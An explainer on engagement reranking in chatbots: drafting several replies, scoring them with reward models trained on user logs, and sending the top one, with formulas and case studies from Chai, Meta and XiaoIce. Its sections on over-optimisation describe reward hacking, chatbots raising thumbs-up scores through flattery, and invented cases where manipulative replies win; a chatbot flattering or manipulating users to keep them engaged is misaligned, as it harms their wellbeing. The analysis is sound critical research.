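# Engagement reranking in conversational AI: choosing chatbot replies by predicted user engagement, and its risks

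## What is engagement reranking?

Engagement reranking is a method of choosing which reply a chatbot sends. The chatbot drafts several replies to the same message, a second model estimates how likely each one is to keep the user talking or bring the user back, and the user sees only the reply with the highest estimate. Engagement here means behaviour that a company can record and takes as a sign of interest, such as sending another message, reacting with a heart or opening the app again the next day.

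The published examples come from social chatbots, which people use for company, role-play or entertainment, and whose replies can't be checked against a correct answer. Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that play friends, mentors and fictional characters, has described using the method on a service that sent over 70 million replies a day. It is unknown how many of its competitors do the same. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the models behind Meta's AI characters, describes the design of two popular companion apps, Character.AI and Replika, as opaque.

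### Drafting, scoring and sending

A chatbot can produce several replies to one message because chance enters into its writing. A language model builds a reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Run the same message through twice and two different replies may come out. A setting called temperature governs how widely they vary. If $z_i$ is the model's raw score for token $i$, the probability of drawing that token at temperature $T$ is

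$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

At a temperature of $T=1$, the model's probabilities are unchanged. Lower values make common words more likely to be drawn, and higher values give rare words a better chance, at some risk of nonsense. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) lists ten replies that Google's chatbot Meena produced this way to the question "Why do you like the ocean?" One is "It's pretty and soothing." Another is longer and mentions snorkelling, a move to Hawaii and a degree in marine biology. Both are acceptable answers, so the system needs another criterion to choose which one to send.

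Engagement reranking uses a reward model to choose which of several candidate replies a chatbot sends. The model takes in the conversation and a candidate reply and returns a score for how good the reply is. Engineers train it on records of what users did after earlier replies, and these records determine what counts as good. Generating N candidates and keeping the one with the highest score is called best-of-N.

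*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure as Chai ran it. When a user sends a message, the chatbot, a six-billion-parameter model that the team had tuned on novels and other literature, generates four replies. A much smaller reward model (the smallest the team tried had 82 million parameters) scores each reply in the context of the recent conversation, and the app sends the user the one with the highest score. The app then logs whether the user writes again, presses the button for a different reply, gives a star rating or leaves. The team trained its reward models on such logs, and new logs can be used to train the next one. The paper leaves to future work a full cycle that would alternately retrain the chatbot and the reward model on the latest conversations.

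The system generates only four drafts because doubling that number would double the computation needed for the conversation, and users dislike waiting. The logs record reactions only to replies the system sent, so nobody learns how a user would have reacted to a discarded draft.

### An invented example

Suppose a user writes, "I had a fight with my sister. I'm going to bed." The chatbot drafts three replies, and the reward model estimates the chance that the user will send another message after each one. The replies and numbers are invented.

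| Candidate reply | Predicted chance of a further message |
|---|---|
| "I'm sorry, that sounds hard. Sleep well, it may look different tomorrow." | 0.35 |
| "Oh no. What did she say to you?" | 0.80 |
| "She had no right to treat you like that. She only thinks of herself." | 0.65 |

The system sends the question. Picking one of the three at random would have given an average chance of 0.60, so by the reward model's estimate, the selection raises the chance by 20 percentage points.

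The question itself is harmless, and a friend might well ask it. But the score that selected it reflects only how likely the user is to send another message, not whether the user gets to sleep, makes peace with the sister or feels glad the next morning to have stayed up. The result also depends on which drafts the chatbot happened to generate. Without the question, it would have sent the condemnation of the sister, which scored 0.65 to the good night's 0.35. A reward model trained to a different standard could have picked the good night from the same three drafts.

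### Four uses of an engagement score

Besides choosing replies live, a company can use a predicted engagement score to select training examples, train the chatbot by reinforcement learning, or decide which version of a model to release. Much of the evidence about engagement and chatbots comes from these other uses, so interpreting it requires knowing what each use changes.

Live selection leaves the chatbot as it was. Switch off the reward model and the old mixture of replies returns.

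A similar procedure uses the score to choose training examples, out of the user's sight. In this method, called rejection sampling, Nie and colleagues take messages from real traffic, have a model draft several replies to each, and keep the best-scoring reply if it clears a set threshold. The next chatbot is trained on the replies they keep. Meta trained its main reward model for this purpose on annotators' comparisons of replies. The team also built models that predict user behaviour and used two of their predictions as additional scores in the ranking: whether the user writes again within ten minutes and whether the user gives a thumbs-up.

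In reinforcement learning, the chatbot generates replies, the reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the chatbot's parameters to make high-scoring replies more probable. Nie and colleagues judged their behaviour predictors unsuitable as direct targets for reinforcement learning. For example, users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, so a chatbot trained on the thumbs-up score can raise it with flattery. The team instead used the predictors to rank training examples and ran reinforcement learning on the annotators' preferences.

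Companies usually decide whether to release a new version by running an A/B test, a live experiment that randomly assigns users to two versions of a product and compares what they do. Meta's tests lasted seven days and typically gave each version a tenth of the traffic. These tests measure users' actual engagement, although a company may first use its reward models to compare the two versions' replies offline. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction between predicted and actual engagement for social media. A platform may rank each item by the predicted probability of a click, and separately decide whether to launch a feature by the change in clicks over an experiment of a week or two. A chatbot company could do either without the other. Even if it never reranks replies, its chatbots can still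 become more engaging over time if it releases whichever version holds users longest.

A score probably shifts replies in much the same direction whether it is used for reranking or for reinforcement learning. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) chose reranking partly because earlier work on machine translation and on learning from pairwise feedback had found that it performs about as well as reinforcement learning. Chai Research planned to use reinforcement learning to match the performance of best-of-N reranking with a single draft.

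Reranking four drafts can only select a reply the chatbot might already have written. Reinforcement learning does not have this limit, and over many updates it can lead the chatbot to replies that score well because the reward model is wrong about them. Pang and colleagues did not try reinforcement learning, but warned that it might need safeguards for this reason. At Meta, one version trained with reinforcement learning had unusually high reward-model scores but lowered the amount of engagement per active user in its live test. A harm found under reinforcement learning may therefore overstate the harm from reranking, and a mild result from reranking four drafts is little evidence that training on the same score is safe.

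Release tests have a different weakness as evidence about replies. Two versions of a model usually differ in several ways at once, so a gain between them cannot be attributed to the scoring of replies. Meta's versions differed in training data and methods, and some added new features. Letting characters generate images on request was enough to raise one of its engagement measures by 1.7%. In Chai's experiments, Irvine and colleagues gave one group of users a chatbot and another group the same chatbot with the reward model added, so a difference between the groups reflects the selection of replies. These experiments provide more direct evidence about engagement reranking in the strict sense, though they come from a company that profits when users stay.

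### Early history

The idea of ranking content by predicted user behaviour comes from social media. Cunningham and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, report that most such platforms rank their feeds primarily by predicted engagement. The ranking is typically based on a weighted sum of predictions, such as the chance that a user will click on a post or "favourite" it. Instagram and Twitter adopted this kind of ranking in 2016. Experiments that removed it show its commercial appeal. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months, although the normal feeds also contained much besides engagement predictions.

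A feed ranks posts that other people have written and shows many of them, so a reader can scroll past the first. A chatbot writes its candidate replies for one person during a conversation, and that person sees only the highest-ranked one.

Microsoft's XiaoIce, launched in China in 2014, was an early example of a chatbot with engagement as an explicit goal. It had reached more than 660 million users by the time Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018) described it in *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*. They measured its success by the expected number of conversation turns per session, which averaged 23. They conceded that a bland reply such as "I don't understand, what do you mean?" can lengthen a conversation, but argued that few people return to a chatbot that talks like that, so they averaged the figure over one to six months. Averaging over months addresses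 the problem of bland replies, but not of replies that hold people for months and do them no good. Shum, He and Li (2018), in *From Eliza to XiaoIce*, took long sessions as proof of the chatbot's value to users and reported that the longest in China had run for 7,151 turns over more than 29 hours, though a session that long could equally come from someone who was finding it hard to stop.

XiaoIce already gathered candidate replies, often hundreds, from a neural network and from databases of past conversations and other text. It scored them and chose at random among those above a threshold. The ranking model was trained on replies labelled 0, 1 or 2. A 0 meant the reply was irrelevant or lacked empathy and would probably end the conversation, and a 2 meant it was empathetic and would probably keep the conversation going. In the published examples for a user who complains of a stomach ache,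 "Exercise is good for your health" gets 0, a question about drinking hot water gets 1, and "Come and talk to me, just distract yourself" gets 2. Because the scale combines empathy with continuing the conversation, it has no obvious place for a kind reply that ends one, such as a good night. People labelled the replies to text. For comments on users' pictures, Zhou and colleagues derived the ratings automatically from logs of how often users followed up a comment, which makes that part of XiaoIce very close to engagement reranking as Chai later practised it.

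One of their sample conversations resembles the invented one above. The user writes "Okay, I am going to bed", and XiaoIce agrees but mentions dreaming of a favourite singer. The user asks about the singer, and the conversation moves on to a song and an offer to notify the user about concert tickets. The team presents this as a success for a component that changes the subject when a user seems bored or about to leave. That component was separate from the ranking of candidate replies.

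The 2020 chatbot Meena chose its replies by a simple method that Adiwardana and colleagues called sample-and-rank. It generated 20 candidate replies at a temperature of 0.88 and sent the one to which the model itself gave the highest probability. Engagement reranking replaces that probability with a score for predicted user engagement.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2020) noted in *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data* that Reddit, Twitter and Facebook use replies and votes to decide what to display, and applied the same signals to dialogue. They trained models called DialogRPT on 133 million pairs of comments, mostly pairs of Reddit comments answering the same post, to predict which would get more direct replies, a longer thread or more upvotes. The models then scored five possible answers to the message "I love NLP!" (natural language processing). "Me too!"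 came last on every measure. "Can you tell me how it works?" scored highest for a long thread, at 0.696, and a request for a good review paper scored highest for direct replies, at 0.687. A chatbot that chose by predicted upvotes would instead send the answer offering a free textbook, which scored highest for upvotes, at 0.612, but well below both questions on the other two measures.

Gao and colleagues checked their rankings against the preferences of hired judges. Pang and colleagues reranked 20 drafts at a time with models trained on the logs of BlenderBot, a public chatbot from Meta, and also relied mainly on hired judges to evaluate the results. Irvine and colleagues went further in 2023 by training the scorer on the behaviour of an app's own users and testing its choices live on the same app.

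## How is a reply's engagement predicted?

Before a company can train a reward model on its logs, each logged reply needs a label, usually 1 for an engaging reply and 0 for any other. Engineers write a labeling rule, and a program applies it to what the user did after the reply, so nobody reads the replies to label them.

### Did the user keep talking?

The most direct rule counts a reply as engaging if the user went on talking after it. Take a conversation of $T$ turns, a turn being a user message and the chatbot's reply to it. After reply $i$, the user sends another $T-i$ messages. Irvine and colleagues count the reply as engaging if at least $K$ user messages follow it:

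$$y_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } i \le T-K \\ 0 & \text{if } i > T-K \end{cases}$$

In a conversation of six turns with $K=2$, replies 1 to 4 get a 1 and replies 5 and 6 get a 0. Reply 5 gets a 0 because the user sent only one more message after it. With $K=1$, only the last reply of a conversation gets a 0. These labels follow the paper's definition in words, because its printed formula puts one reply in both classes.

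Choosing $K$ means guessing which replies put the user off. Setting it to 1 assumes that only the last reply made the user leave, while a higher value assumes that the user had already been losing interest. Irvine and colleagues tried 1, 2, 4 and 8 in live tests and found no benefit from going above 2.

The dataset has one row for every reply, so long conversations carry a lot of weight. Of the 531,044 conversations on Chai's app on 25 October 2022, half lasted ten messages or fewer, but about one in a thousand ran past 5,000. A conversation of 5,000 messages supplies as many rows as 500 conversations of ten messages, and with $K=2$ all but two of its roughly 2,500 replies count as engaging. Chai Research drew 12 million rows at random from over 50 million for one of its published scorers, according to the model card of its *gpt2 xl retry and continue 12m reward model*. A scorer trained on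 such a sample learns disproportionately from the app's heaviest users.

Nie and colleagues at Meta set a ten-minute limit, so a user who takes a phone call and answers after 15 minutes counts the same as one who never returns.

Continuing to talk is weak evidence of approval, and some researchers don't count it as approval. *WildReward* (2026), which also takes its labels from users' next messages, classes "Okay, next question" as neutral or unclear. It counts a message as positive engagement only if the message builds on the reply and expresses interest or pleasure, as in "That's helpful — can we apply it to drones?" The continuation rule would label the chatbot's reply 1 in both cases.

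### Retries, ratings and reactions

Engineers can also make labels from retries (requests for a different reply), star ratings, emoji reactions, and the length and tone of the user's next message. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a scorer on users' heart reactions to Meta AI, Meta's general assistant. They used it for reinforcement learning and for comparing models before release, not for reranking, but they built its labels in the same way.

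| Signal | A reply gets the label 1 if | Described by |
|---|---|---|
| Continuation | at least $K$ user messages follow it | Irvine and colleagues |
| Prompt answer | the user writes again within ten minutes | Nie and colleagues |
| No retry | the user does not ask for a different reply | Irvine and colleagues |
| Star rating | the user gives it at least $S$ stars out of four | Irvine and colleagues |
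| Message length | the user's next message has at least $k$ words (5 or 20) | Pang and colleagues |
| Sentiment | the next message is positive (in a looser version, positive or neutral) and has at least 5 words | Pang and colleagues |
| Joy | the next message is joyful and has at least 5 words | Pang and colleagues |
| Heart | the user reacts with a heart | Han and colleagues, Nie and colleagues |
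| Thumbs-up | the user reacts with a thumbs-up | Nie and colleagues |

Nie and colleagues also tried predicting thumbs-down reactions and written feedback. They treated both as signs of a poor reply, so a high predicted probability of either counts against a candidate reply.

Some of these signals are much more common than others. Chai Research reported on its blog that a conversation had roughly 11 replies, and that users retried about 20% of replies, edited 3% and rated 1%. That came to 14 million retries a day but only 700,000 ratings. Because the company thought no single measure defines an engaging reply, it looked mainly for signs of a bad one: the conversation ended, the user retried, or the user rewrote the reply, typically in frustration after several retries.

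On a role-play app, a retry may not mean that the user rejected the reply. MiniMax, the company behind the apps Talkie and Xingye, found that its users retry mostly at turning points in a story, such as a confession of love, to get the moment exactly as they want it. If so, a retry can come from a deeply absorbed user, but the label still counts the reply as a failure. The absence of a retry is also ambiguous, since a user who dislikes a reply may carry on anyway.

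Star ratings are the most explicit of these signals, but they do little to distinguish most replies from one another. On Chai's app, 84.3% of ratings were four stars, the maximum, and only 1.6% were one star. If the rule requires at least two stars, about 98% of rated replies get a 1, and a scorer could be about 98% accurate by giving every reply a 1.

Pang and colleagues used two existing models to label the tone of messages. One, trained on tweets, classified messages as positive, neutral or negative, and the other sorted them into emotions such as joy, anger and surprise. Both did badly on very short messages, which is one reason for the five-word minimum. Any mistakes these models make become errors in the labels. Length can be measured without such a model, but it is ambiguous because, as the team noted, a long message can be a tirade against the chatbot.

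In *Understanding and predicting user dissatisfaction in a neural generative chatbot*, See and Manning (2021) used complaints instead. They studied Chirpy Cardinal, a chatbot available to Amazon's customers through the Alexa voice assistant. They used a program to flag user utterances such as "you already said that" or "what do you mean", then trained a model to predict, from the conversation and a candidate reply, whether the user would respond in one of these ways. People who compared the results judged that ranking candidate replies by this prediction selected better ones.

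Users gave hearts to about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages, so a random sample of a million messages would contain only about a thousand hearts. Han and colleagues instead assembled a million examples, 10% of which had hearts. This oversampling makes the predicted probabilities too high, but in principle it multiplies every reply's odds of a heart by the same factor, so the ranking of replies stays the same.

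### From labels to a score

The scorer is usually a language model with a different ending. In place of the last layer, which gives a score to every token in the vocabulary, engineers put one that produces a single number $u$ for the whole text. A standard function then turns this number into a probability between 0 and 1:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

The scorer receives the candidate reply and only part of the conversation. Chai's published scorer takes only the last 256 tokens, and Han and colleagues gave theirs up to ten turns. A promise the chatbot made last week, or a quarrel at the start of a long conversation, doesn't affect the score unless someone mentions it again.

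During training, the model predicts a probability $p$ for each logged reply, and the training program compares it with the label $y$. The usual measure of error is binary cross-entropy:

$$L = -\left[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\right]$$

Only one of the two terms counts for any given example. Suppose the model predicted a 0.8 chance of another message. If the user did write again, the loss is $-\log 0.8$, or about 0.22. If the user left, it is $-\log 0.2$, or about 1.61. The loss is therefore largest for confident mistakes. The program adjusts the model's parameters in small steps to reduce the average loss, which is lowest when the predictions match how often users write again. If users wrote again after 80 of 100 replies that look alike to the model, the best prediction for each of them is 0.8.

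A team can use several signals by training a scorer for each and adding up the scores, or by combining the signals in one label. Chai Research tried both and found that separate scorers did not do significantly better and were more complicated to run. Its combined label gives a reply a 1 only if at least two more user messages follow and the user does not retry it. The label does not measure harmfulness, truthfulness or helpfulness, and Chai Research warns in the model card that it did not optimise the scorer for them.

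Predictions for single replies are not very accurate. Pang and colleagues tested their scorers on data with equal numbers of 1s and 0s, where guessing would be right half the time. The scorer that predicted whether the user would reply was right 68% of the time. The best scorer predicted whether the next message would have at least 20 words and was right 76% of the time. The worst predicted the looser sentiment label and was right 60% of the time. The team also tried to predict anger or disgust, reached about 55%, and dropped that scorer.

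A scorer that is mediocre at predicting engagement with single replies can still be good at forecasting which chatbot will collect more hearts. Han and colleagues averaged their heart scores over 10,000 fixed prompts for each of ten successive chatbots, and these averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts when each chatbot went live. Averaging over thousands of replies largely cancels out random errors, but not errors that are always in the same direction.

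### Where the labels mislead

Users often end a conversation for reasons unrelated to the chatbot's last reply, such as catching a bus or going to sleep. Chai also cut some conversations off by limiting non-paying users to 70 messages a day, and the distribution of conversation lengths has a visible spike at 70. The continuation rule counts the last replies before this cut-off as unengaging, even though these users had just used all their messages for the day on one conversation.

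The last reply can also be labelled unengaging because of an earlier mistake. See and Manning examined 100 randomly chosen exchanges with Chirpy Cardinal and found errors by the chatbot in 53. Users expressed dissatisfaction straight away in only 8 of these. But users who had already shown dissatisfaction were more likely to criticise the chatbot or quit after a later error. With $K=1$, the reply containing the first mistake would be labelled engaging because the user stayed, and only the last reply would be labelled unengaging.

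The endings do carry some information about the replies before them. In the same study, users were more likely to end the conversation or the topic after replies that were repetitive, unclear or insulting. With enough data, a scorer can learn such patterns, because unrelated interruptions, such as a bus arriving, are spread roughly evenly across good and bad replies. Systematic errors are harder to deal with, and Nie and colleagues reported four in their models of user behaviour.

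One problem is delayed feedback. Users often don't rate an early clarifying question, but give a thumbs-up to the concrete answer at the end. The scorer then learns to prefer long answers over clarifying questions, even when a clarifying question made the good answer possible.

Another bias is that thumbs-up reactions cluster at farewells. Hearts do too. In Han and colleagues' data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. Users may be reacting to the whole conversation, but the label attaches the reaction to the farewell. The continuation label has the opposite bias because it gives a 0 to a reply that ends the conversation, so a warm goodbye can count as a success or a failure depending on which button or behaviour the engineers chose to log.

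The other two biases come from the conversation around the reply. The ratio of positive to negative labels varies widely between types of conversation, such as romantic role-play and requests for images, so a scorer can predict the label fairly well from the type alone. Scorers also relied too heavily on the user's mood in earlier turns. If the user was already delighted, the next reply tended to score well regardless of its quality.

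For reranking, these two biases matter less than they might seem to. The raw score for a reply $r$ in a conversation $x$ can be split into a part that depends on the conversation alone and a part that depends on the reply:

$$u(x,r) = a(x) + b(x,r)$$

All the candidates answer the same message, so $a(x)$ is the same for each and doesn't affect their ranking. A scorer that only detects romantic role-play in the conversation raises every draft's score equally. But a draft can still gain an advantage if it has features of a high-scoring type of conversation itself, for instance by turning flirtatious.

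It is also hard to measure how well a scorer chooses between drafts. Han and colleagues report that, given one message that received a heart and one that did not, their scorer ranks the first higher 85% of the time. But the two messages generally come from different conversations, so part of that success may come from $a(x)$, which doesn't help choose between drafts. Gao and colleagues avoided much of this problem by comparing Reddit comments on the same post, but a chatbot that sends one reply to each message produces few such pairs.

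Han and colleagues tested how much accuracy a scorer loses when it is trained without pairs of replies. They took a public dataset of human comparisons between two replies to the same request, kept only one reply from each pair, and trained a scorer on the resulting unrelated examples. It identified the preferred reply only about 3% less accurately than a scorer trained on the full pairs, and the gap narrowed as the data grew. This is encouraging, but the labels in that dataset were judgements of the reply itself. A user may give a heart because of the reply, the conversation or a good day, and the experiment did not include that ambiguity.

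Users also seldom reward a refusal, even when refusing is right, and the heart scorer sometimes gave valid refusals low scores. The team tried filtering such cases out of the training data, which had little effect, and relied on a separate safety score to counteract these low scores.

### Predicting whether users come back

Companies with a chat app generally care more about retention than about the next message. Chai Research calls retention its "north star metric" and defines it as the percentage of new users who send at least one message on day 30. No published scorer described here predicts retention from a single reply. Han and colleagues write that very long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to model, and list it among the signals to explore in future.

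The main difficulty is that a great many replies share one outcome. Suppose a new user receives 300 replies in the first month and comes back on day 30. A retention label would give all 300 a 1, including the dull ones. If the user had left because of a new job or a broken phone, all 300 would get a 0. Any one reply affects the outcome very little compared with everything else, so a scorer would need enormous amounts of data to detect its effect, and could easily learn the same shortcut as before, which is to recognise the kind of user who stays.

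Predictions get less accurate further ahead, even within a single conversation. Pang and colleagues tried to predict from one reply whether the user would send at least 2, 3, 5 or 10 more messages, and never got above 59% accuracy. Predicting the total number of words the user would still write went no better, and they abandoned both labels. Some message features do correlate with longer conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that after the user or chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. But romantic conversations may run long whatever the chatbot says at a particular point, so this figure doesn't measure the effect of choosing a romantic reply.

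Retention is also slow to measure. Irvine and colleagues had to keep the same users on the same chatbot for 30 days, even if the chatbot was bad. MiniMax found even tests of a week or more too slow. It also found that its long-term users had grown used to their characters' voices, so a change of model could feel wrong to them even when the new model was better. A poor result might then reflect the change itself rather than the quality of the new model.

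Companies therefore look for a measure that correlates with retention but is quicker to obtain. Chai used average conversation length. *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), a later paper from Chai, cautions that retention may not match what is "of true interest". It measures the average time spent per visiting user, based on the share of a group that is active around a given moment. This measure compares groups of users, so it can't label individual replies. MiniMax reports that session duration predicts satisfaction well and the number of turns predicts it less well. If this holds elsewhere, it is a weakness of labels that count messages.

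Han and colleagues chose the heart partly because users who gave hearts were more likely to be active 8 to 14 days after their first day, even after controlling for how many prompts they sent on that first day and how often they generated images. Thumbs-up reactions were also linked to later activity, but more weakly. People who already like the assistant probably give more hearts and stay longer, so the correlation does not establish that choosing a reply to win a heart will bring anyone back. In Chai's live tests, the continuation label lengthened conversations more than the retry label did, but the retry label kept more users.

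## What does picking the top-scored reply do?

Reranking can send only replies the chatbot might have written anyway, but it can make a rare kind of reply common.

### From rare drafts to common replies

Suppose that 10% of a chatbot's drafts reproach the user for leaving, and that the scorer always ranks a reproach above any other draft. The system then sends a reproach whenever at least one of the N drafts contains one. A single draft is free of reproach with probability 0.9, so the chance of sending one is

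$$P = 1 - 0.9^N$$

At most, 34% of the replies sent will be reproaches with four drafts, 81% with 16 and 88% with 20. The share will be lower if the scorer ranks reproaches first only some of the time.

Picking the top-scored reply also suppresses the kind of reply the scorer ranks last, because the system sends one only when every draft is of that kind. Suppose each draft to a user who is going to bed has a 50% chance of being a good night message, and the scorer always ranks those messages last. With four drafts, the user gets a good night message one time in 16. With 16 drafts, the user gets one only one time in 65,536.

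Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the general rule for replies with no tied scores. Let $F(y)$ be the chance that a random draft scores no higher than reply $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the chance that it scores strictly lower. The probability of sending $y$ is then

$$\pi_N(y) = F(y)^N - F^-(y)^N$$

Suppose that, in the earlier example of the quarrel with a sister, the chatbot only ever writes the three replies given there, each a third of the time.

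| Reply | One draft | Best of 4 | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What did she say to you?" | 33% | 80% | 99.8% |
| Condemning the sister | 33% | 19% | 0.2% |
| Good night | 33% | 1% | almost never |

The predicted chances of a further message (0.80, 0.65 and 0.35) don't appear in this calculation because only their order matters. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) point out in *BOND* that any change to the scores that preserves their order leaves best-of-N unchanged. A scorer that always puts the question slightly ahead therefore has the same effect as one that always puts it far ahead. Their formula also implies that no reply can become more than N times as likely as it was in a single draft.

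### How far selection moves the replies

Researchers usually summarise the overall change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If $\pi(y)$ is the probability that a single draft is reply $y$, the divergence is

$$D = \sum_y \pi_N(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi_N(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

The fraction is the number of times likelier selection has made a reply, and the sum averages its logarithm over the replies users receive. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For best-of-N the divergence has a simple upper bound:

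$$D \le \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

The bound is 0.64 nats for four drafts and 1.84 for 16. Exponentiating it shows that with four drafts, selection makes the replies users receive at most about 1.9 times as likely, on a geometric average, as they would be without selection. With 16 drafts, the limit is about 6.3 times.

Earlier papers treated this bound as the exact divergence, but Beirami and colleagues showed that this is wrong. If a chatbot can give only two replies, both equally likely, the divergence is 0.46 nats with four drafts and never exceeds 0.69, however many drafts the system compares. The bound is close to the true value when every exact wording is improbable, because the drafts are then almost always different. That should be the case for most chat replies longer than a few words.

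One kind of reply can become much more common even when the divergence is small. If 1% of drafts are of a kind that always wins, best-of-4 raises that kind's share of replies to 3.9%. The divergence is under 0.03 nats when measured only by whether a reply is of that kind. A service that sends 70 million replies a day would send about 2.8 million of that kind instead of 700,000.

### Why the winner tends to be overrated

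Write a reply's score $s$ as its true value $v$ plus an error $e$:

$$s = v + e$$

Let $v$ be the actual chance that the user writes again. Even if the scorer's errors average out to zero over all drafts, it tends to overestimate $v$ for the top-scored ones. A draft reaches the top partly because its $v$ is high and partly because the scorer overestimated it. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this with the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

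Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the size of the effect for random errors. If $v$ and $e$ are independent and normally distributed, and $\bar v$ is the average value of a draft, the expected value of a reply with score $s$ is

$$E[v \mid s] = \bar v + (s-\bar v)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(v)}{\mathrm{Var}(v)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

If the drafts' true values and the scoring errors vary equally, on average half of the top draft's score above the mean is error. With a standard deviation of 1 for each, the best of four drafts scores 1.46 above average but is only 0.73 better. The best of 16 scores 2.50 above average and is 1.25 better. The overestimate grows with the number of drafts, but so does the true value of the chosen draft. Random error like this reduces the gain from selection but doesn't make the replies worse.

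Scoring errors that consistently favour a harmful kind of reply can make the chosen replies worse. In another invented case, 2% of drafts are manipulative and always get the top score, though each is worth −3 to the user. The other 98% have values with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the scorer ranks them perfectly.

| Drafts | Chance of sending a manipulative reply | Average value to the user |
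|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | −0.06 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.72 |
| 16 | 28% | 0.45 |
| 64 | 73% | −1.5 |

As the number of drafts grows, the average benefit to users first rises, because the scorer ranks ordinary drafts well, and then falls, because manipulative drafts are increasingly chosen instead. With four drafts, the average user is much better off than with one, but manipulative replies are almost four times as common. A company that measured only the average would see the improvement and miss the increase in manipulation.

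An engagement score can favour a manipulative reply for two reasons. The scorer may wrongly predict that users will answer it, in which case new logs will record them leaving and the next scorer can be trained to correct the error. Or the scorer may correctly predict that users will answer, even though answering does them no good. More data can't correct this second problem, because a perfect predictor of the next message would still choose the manipulative reply. Most research on over-optimisation measures how far a scorer departs from the standard it was trained to predict. Gao, Schulman and Hilton state that their experiments leave out any mismatch between that standard and what people want.

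### What experiments on over-optimisation found

To measure over-optimisation without paying for huge numbers of human judgements, the three OpenAI researchers used a reward model with six billion parameters as a stand-in for people. It labelled pairs of replies, and the team trained smaller scorers, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then let a small scorer choose the best of N replies and checked the choice with the large model. As N grew, the large model's score for the chosen reply rose and later fell. With $d=\sqrt{D}$, the square root of the divergence, the curve followed

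$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

$\alpha$ is the initial gain and $\beta$ is the damage from pushing further, so the best point is at $d=\alpha/2\beta$. The team chose this formula using data up to N=1,000, then tested its predictions up to N=60,000. Larger scorers had a smaller $\beta$. The researchers attributed the decline mainly to replies unfamiliar to the scorer. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, a scorer may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps.

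N=1,000 corresponds to about 6 nats, compared with at most 0.64 for the four drafts on Chai's app. Reranking four drafts is therefore very weak selection by the standards of these experiments, and a decline caused by unfamiliar replies is unlikely to explain any harm it does. But even weak selection can favor a kind of reply that the scorer consistently overrates, as the 34% at the start of this section shows.

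Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of training data to the picture. They proved, for an idealised model with normally distributed values, that selection can improve a reply by at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{D,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the replies' true values, $M$ the number of comparisons in the training data, and $p$ the share of all possible replies that would suit a given message. With four drafts the first term limits the gain to about 1.13 standard deviations, and even a perfect scorer would average only 1.03. With very many drafts the data become the limit, and a weak one to push against: squaring the number of comparisons raises it by only about 41%. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons and 8,192 replies per message, the best achievable gain followed this square-root-of-a-logarithm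 pattern closely. It still did so, a little less tightly, when the team added noise that reversed about a third of the labels.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved that best-of-N can get worse without limit as N grows. Up to constant and logarithmic factors, they bound its shortfall from a good comparison policy by

$$\frac{C}{N} + \sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon$$

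$C$ is large when the chatbot seldom writes good replies. The first term shrinks with more drafts because a good reply has more chances to appear. The second term contains $\varepsilon$, the scorer's typical error on an ordinary draft. It grows with $\sqrt{N}$ because selection can make a badly misjudged draft up to $N$ times as likely. The typical error on the replies users receive is therefore at most twice $\varepsilon$ with four drafts and four times $\varepsilon$ with 16. Khalaf and colleagues describe four ways true quality can change as selection gets stronger: it may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. Which one occurs depends on how the scorer errs, especially among the replies it rates highest.

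### Hedged and pessimistic selection

Several selection rules reduce over-optimisation by relying less on the single highest score. The simplest is soft best-of-N, which draws the reply at random and gives higher-scored drafts better odds:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\lambda s_i}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda s_j}}$$

At $\lambda=0$ every draft is equally likely to be sent, and a very large $\lambda$ gives ordinary best-of-N. For the three drafts about the sister, the softer rule with $\lambda=5$ would send the question 63% of the time, the condemnation 30% and the good night 7%. It would sometimes send the good night, which best-of-N never would, but it would send the condemnation more often because it still favors drafts with higher engagement scores.

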